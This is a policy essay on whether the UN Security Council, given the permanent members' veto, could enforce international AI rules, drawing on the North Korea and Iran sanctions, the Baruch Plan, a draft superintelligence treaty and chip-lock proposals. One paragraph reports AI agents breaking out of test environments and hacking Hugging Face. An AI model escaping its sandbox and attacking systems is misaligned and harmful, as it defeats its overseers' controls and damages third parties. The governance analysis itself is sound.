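North Korea is the main evidence against the idea that a permanent member always protects its allies. Between October 2006 and December 2017 the Council unanimously adopted a series of sanctions resolutions against it. By the end they banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and required other states to send its workers home. China, its ally and by far its largest trading partner, voted for all of them. The sanctions were not effective even with the permanent members in agreement,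 and North Korea carried out six nuclear tests in those years.

The agreement also broke down. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over missile tests. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. That October, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate. The sanctions remained in force, since lifting them would require a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could also veto.

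The North Korean case suggests that the Council could enforce an AI rule against a third state if the United States and China both wanted it to. Such a rule could be worth having if the danger came from a smaller state or a terrorist group, but it would do nothing about the American and Chinese laboratories that build the most capable systems.

### What governments have told the Council about AI

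Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the Council's first formal meeting on AI to July 2023, during a British presidency, and its second to December 2024, during an American one. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at a third meeting, which South Korea organised in September 2025, that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

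On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) traces the meeting to an incident in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

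Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted governments to license the most advanced AI systems as they license nuclear power, according to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the other requests. Bengio also asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a system for states to verify one another's commitments. In Xinhua's account, none of the three asked the Council to punish states that break the rules.

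The United States refused even the milder steps if they required new institutions. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards, but he planned to pursue it through the G20, where no state has a formal veto and decisions are not binding.

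China took the opposite position from the United States on the UN's role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026) and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for a global framework with broad consensus (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). But supporting the UN as a forum does not mean accepting UN enforcement. Fu also said that states have the right to choose their own AI technology. At another Council debate in November, he opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). A consensus-based framework would probably let China refuse an inspection or a penalty as easily as the United States could.

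The Council did not consider a draft on enforcing AI rules at any of these meetings, so the speeches show positions, not vetoes. Governments sometimes vote for more than their general statements suggest. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2004 it sponsored resolution 1540, in which the Council unanimously ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Unlike resolution 1540, which was aimed at others, the protocol would have brought inspectors to American laboratories. A similar resolution on terrorists' use of AI looks possible, since both Amodei and Fu spoke in favour of action against such misuse.

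### Whether rules are useful without punishment

The premise that binding rules need someone to punish violators is the easiest to challenge. Wasil thinks an inspection agency is valuable even if it can't enforce anything, because it gives governments facts they can trust. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow support this. START I, which cut both sides' long-range arsenals, provided for inspections and a joint commission that worked by consensus, with no outside body to punish either side. Wasil and colleagues note that the two governments settled their disputes over the treaty through the commission and ordinary diplomacy. Each side complied because the other could see a violation and respond by no longer complying itself.

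That arrangement lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The arrangement also worked because cheating on missiles is slow, so a state that discovered new silos had years to build its own.

AI may not allow that much time. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, applies the nuclear idea of "breakout time" to AI. The term means the time a state would need to build a bomb once it had decided to. The 2015 agreement kept Iran's at about a year, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent for some specific but important changes in AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows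 and that the most dangerous activities might take months.

If Brundage's shorter times are right, the Council could be too slow even without the veto. It took ten months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's referral, though no member cast a veto. It can move faster, as it did on the day North Korea invaded the South in 1950, but even a resolution adopted within hours would come too late to stop something that takes minutes. Rules would then have to prevent violations, for instance through limits on computing hardware. Wasil and colleagues mention chips that would alert an international authority if someone ran unauthorised code on them. Someone would still have to decide how to respond to an alert, and if that were the Council, a permanent member could veto the response.

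Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI. He thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips and another, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but would find it much harder to track the top thousand, or to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its research. He mainly warns that good inspections do not determine what happens next. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, yet the country was being bombed as he wrote.

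### Whether the veto is the real obstacle

One reply is that the UN could not enforce AI rules against a great power even without the veto, because the veto only reflects the existing balance of power. If the Charter had no veto and nine Council members voted to impose sanctions on the United States for an illegal AI project, other states would have to cut themselves off from the American market, American banks and probably American AI. Most would avoid doing so. The General Assembly has no veto, yet the Soviet Union kept its troops in Hungary in 1956 despite the Assembly's demands that it withdraw them.

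This argument is persuasive about sanctions and military force, but less so about investigations, which require little from other states. Russia's power explains why nobody would fight it over Syria, but the team investigating chemical attacks there closed because of the veto. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members, and twelve on the last attempt, had voted to keep it going. For AI, the most avoidable damage from the veto may therefore be to inspections, if the inspectors depend on the Council for their mandate.

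Another reply is that fear could bring the permanent members together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. A government that believed this would have strong reason to follow the rules itself and no reason to shield a country that broke them. Despite their Cold War rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and they cooperated on treaties to make one less likely.

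But the governments would have to hold this belief at the same time and about the same project, and the American statements to the Council suggest that Washington does not hold it now. There is some sign of a narrower common interest. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and by October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal on incidents. The two governments worked this out between themselves, outside the Council.

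Even governments that feared losing control of AI could disagree about whether a particular system was dangerous. A state accused of breaking the rules would probably say its project was safe, and might sincerely believe so. Brundage points to a similar dispute in which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, although they largely agreed on what the inspectors had found. If the accused state were the United States or China, it could act on its own judgement of the evidence and veto any measure against itself.

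## Designs for an AI body that would face the same problem

Suppose inspectors report that the United States or China is training an AI model that an international agreement prohibits, and the accused government refuses to stop. Under the referral model used by the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, the Security Council decides how to respond. If it can't agree, the default is no penalty, and states that act without it do so at their own expense. The main alternatives change the voting rule, the default or the forum.

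### Removing the veto

The United States proposed limiting the veto less than six months after the Security Council first met. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The plan built on an earlier American report, but Baruch added the demand that no state be able to veto its punishment for breaking the atomic rules. He wanted to keep the veto on every other subject.

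Under Baruch's rule, a majority could have ordered the punishment of a permanent member, but the rule would not have made that punishment any less dangerous to carry out. Punishing the Soviet Union would probably have meant war, and punishing the United States would have meant fighting the only state with atomic bombs.

Gromyko answered on 19 June with his own plan. States would sign a convention banning atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violators under their own laws. Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. Gromyko rejected any change to the veto as an attack on the unanimity of the great powers. In March 1947 he told the Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the control body.

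The Commission consisted of the eleven Council members and Canada. On 30 December 1946 it approved a report based on Baruch's plan, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued until May 1948, when the Commission declared an impasse. On 22 June the United States asked the Council to approve the Commission's reports. Nine members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed the draft. Ukraine also voted against it. The Council then sent the reports to the General Assembly, which endorsed the majority's plan that November. After more fruitless talks, the Council passed the matter to the Assembly again on 16 September 1949. A week later, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

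In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the endorsement of a plan it had already refused. Even without the veto, a treaty could have bound the Soviet Union only if it signed, just as an amendment to the Charter could take effect only if it ratified the change.

Baruch's clause on the veto was only one of several obstacles to his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined". They point to conflicting American and Soviet interests around the world and to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. In their account, the American administration had given up any hope it had for international control by mid-1946.

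The clause probably mattered less than inspection and the American monopoly. Inspectors would have opened the secretive Soviet Union to foreigners and exposed the bomb project it had accelerated after Hiroshima. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs and its knowledge of how to make them. In December 1946 Molotov conceded that the veto would apply only to the Council's decisions and not to the inspectors' daily work, but this brought the two sides no closer. The clause still harmed the talks by giving Gromyko an objection of principle that he could defend in public. Acheson, whose committee had produced the earlier report, later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to a treaty and made Soviet acceptance very unlikely.

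Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case. They also think AI would be harder to control in some ways, because private companies do most of the work and states would find it harder to verify what their rivals were doing. But neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on advanced AI today, so neither would be asking the other to accept permanent inferiority to get an agreement.

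Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants a treaty of similar reach for the most dangerous AI. To avoid the veto, he proposes that states draft it in a constituent assembly, modeled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. That convention let nine of the thirteen states bring the Constitution into force without the others. Rhode Island joined last, in 1790, while Congress was considering a bill to cut off trade with it. This method can work against a small holdout. If the holdout were the United States or China, the other states would have a treaty without the country they most needed to bind.

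### Keeping the veto and letting states act alone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that the great powers will insist on a veto. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their paper includes a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in AI training. That limit was slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.

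An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that monitors chips and training. For medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the need for agreement would favour caution, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it started. Either country could therefore stop a run by refusing.

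The veto would also protect either of the two members if it carried out a prohibited training run. The Executive Council could demand that a state give up AI hardware, or could call for sanctions, but the accused would have to agree. The technical body can order a pause in training if it sees worrying behaviour, and the accused could veto that too. Even a challenge inspection, at a site that a state has not declared, needs the consent of both members, so the suspect could block it. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the OPCW's, although the OPCW's go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them.

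The proposal relies on national intelligence to make up for some of this weakness. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. If one country kept inspectors out of a suspicious building, the other would still see the evidence that had raised the suspicion.

Article XII of the draft lets parties act when the Executive Council is deadlocked. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any party may take "Protective Actions", alone or with others, without prior approval. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate for a measured attack or treat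 it as an act of aggression. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could block a finding against itself if the review required consensus.

So if China were training a prohibited model, the United States could decide on its own to attack, and the Chinese veto would not matter. But the United States would be attacking a nuclear power, which might well deny the violation and retaliate, whatever it had promised in the treaty. Most other parties would have no realistic way to use their right against either country. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Eisenhower's caution over Hungary is a closer parallel, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

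The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Under Article 103, Charter obligations override those in other treaties, so an AI agreement could not exempt its parties from the Charter's ban on the use of force.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but they expect it to come if leaders understand the danger. Article XII would be riskiest if only one of the two governments were convinced of the danger.

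### Reversing the default

The Council used a different method for Iran, keeping the veto but changing the question on which members would vote. The five permanent members, Germany, the European Union and Iran reached a nuclear deal in July 2015, and the Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution provided for lifting the UN sanctions on Iran and included a procedure, called snapback, for restoring them.

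*UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) explains how the sanctions could return. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously breaking its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. If the draft failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing the draft, while Iran's friends on the Council could not use a veto to stop them.

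France, Germany and Britain made the notification on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On 19 September the draft to continue sanctions relief received four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, with nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months and lost by the same margin. According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions came back into force on 27 September.

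Russia and China rejected this. The Russian delegate told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own obligations. It also said that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme.

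The dispute spread to the bodies meant to supervise the sanctions. In June 2026 Russia and China objected to a briefing on the work of the Council's sanctions committee for Iran. They lost the procedural vote eleven to two, but the American delegate complained that they were also blocking the committee's regular report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. That September Russia and China used their veto to end the panel of experts. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols 2026) reports that the panel had had no members for a year, because the Council had to appoint them by consensus and could not agree. France is considering a substitute outside the Council, according to the South Korean news site iNews24.

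Snapback therefore restored the sanctions over the objections of two permanent members, which no ordinary resolution could have done. But it could not make those members apply the sanctions or help monitor them. The procedure also depends heavily on whether other governments recognize its use as valid. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, claiming that it still had the right to do so. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

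A snapback clause could work well for enforcing AI rules against a smaller state. Using it against the United States or China would be much harder, because snapback can only restore penalties that already exist. Neither country is under UN sanctions, so both would have to approve penalties against themselves in advance. They might do so if each thought the other more likely to cheat. Either could then bring the penalties into force by vetoing their continued suspension, but the other would probably deny that the procedure had ever begun, as Russia did.

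A monitoring body for AI would at least need to keep operating by default. Resolution 2231 made the return of the sanctions automatic, but the expert panel still needed appointments by consensus and a renewed mandate. An AI agreement could let inspectors continue until a majority voted to dismiss them.

### Chips that need every major state's approval

Hardware could also reverse the default. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes AI chips with a secure processor that checks whether each computation follows an agreed set of rules. The rules would come in software updates, and every major state or bloc in a small group of "approvers" would have to sign each update. An update would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock if no new one had arrived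 by then.

Under this arrangement a veto stops development, whereas a Security Council veto stops enforcement. Aarne and Petrie mention the view that this is good, since AI development could endanger everyone and all the major powers should have to consent to it. If the chips worked as intended, the prohibited training run in the test case would never start, so nobody would have to vote on a punishment or risk a war to carry it out.

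A state that refused to sign an update would eventually lock chips all over the world, including its own, and could demand concessions in return for its signature. The danger would be greatest if that state had secretly found a way around the lock, because it could then disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie would reduce this risk by letting one approver, or a majority, extend the life of the current update. But if one signature were enough, a state could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones.

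Locking only the violator's chips would bring back the veto problem. Aarne and Petrie discuss operating licences that authorities could withhold from particular chips. To prevent abuse, they suggest that a licence from any one major state could be enough, so disabling someone's chips would require all the major states to refuse. A great power accused of breaking the rules could then license its own chips.

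They also model whether two rival powers would keep an agreement of this kind. Continued cooperation has a value of 1 for each side, and both losing an AI race and a catastrophe have a value of 0. *W* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay as long as

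*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cooperation is stable until the cheater's chance of winning exceeds about 74 per cent. This result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. Aarne and Petrie say that a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put the value of winning, *W*, between 2 and 10. At a value of 3, with the same risk of catastrophe, a government would do better by cheating even if it gained no advantage in the race, because 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 is 1.35, and cooperation is worth only 1.

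They conclude that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable than ones that lock chips. If inspectors caught a violation, the other side could respond at once, but a state whose chips were locked would have to unlock them first. Locks also pose large technical difficulties. Nobody yet knows how to write a program that reliably tells dangerous computations from harmless ones, and states would have to keep track of the many powerful chips that already exist without locks.

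### The General Assembly and the G20

Other proposals avoid the Security Council altogether. In May 2025 an expert panel that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell reported on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The report went to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents with no formal powers. The panel recommended a special session of the Assembly, an observatory to warn of dangerous developments, a system for certifying safe AI, a framework convention and a study of a possible UN agency.

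The Assembly could hold the session and set up the observatory without the consent of the United States or China. It similarly appointed the forty members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the convention would bind only states that ratified it, and certification would matter only if governments or customers refused to use uncertified systems. In the test case, the observatory could publish evidence of the training run if it could gather that evidence without access to the data centre. The Assembly could then condemn the run and recommend sanctions, under Uniting for Peace or in an ordinary session, and each state would decide whether to impose them.

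Such steps could win wide support. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five. Neither country could block the resolution there, but it did not oblige them to change anything about their armed forces.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the text or refuse to join it, much as it could in the Security Council.

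A compact could still be useful if the leading AI states agreed to disclose incidents, since inspectors or rival governments would then have a commitment to cite. It could not force an unwilling state to admit inspectors, and the G20 has no sanctions. Even expelling a member would be hard. President Joe Biden called for Russia's removal in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but other members objected and Russia kept its seat.
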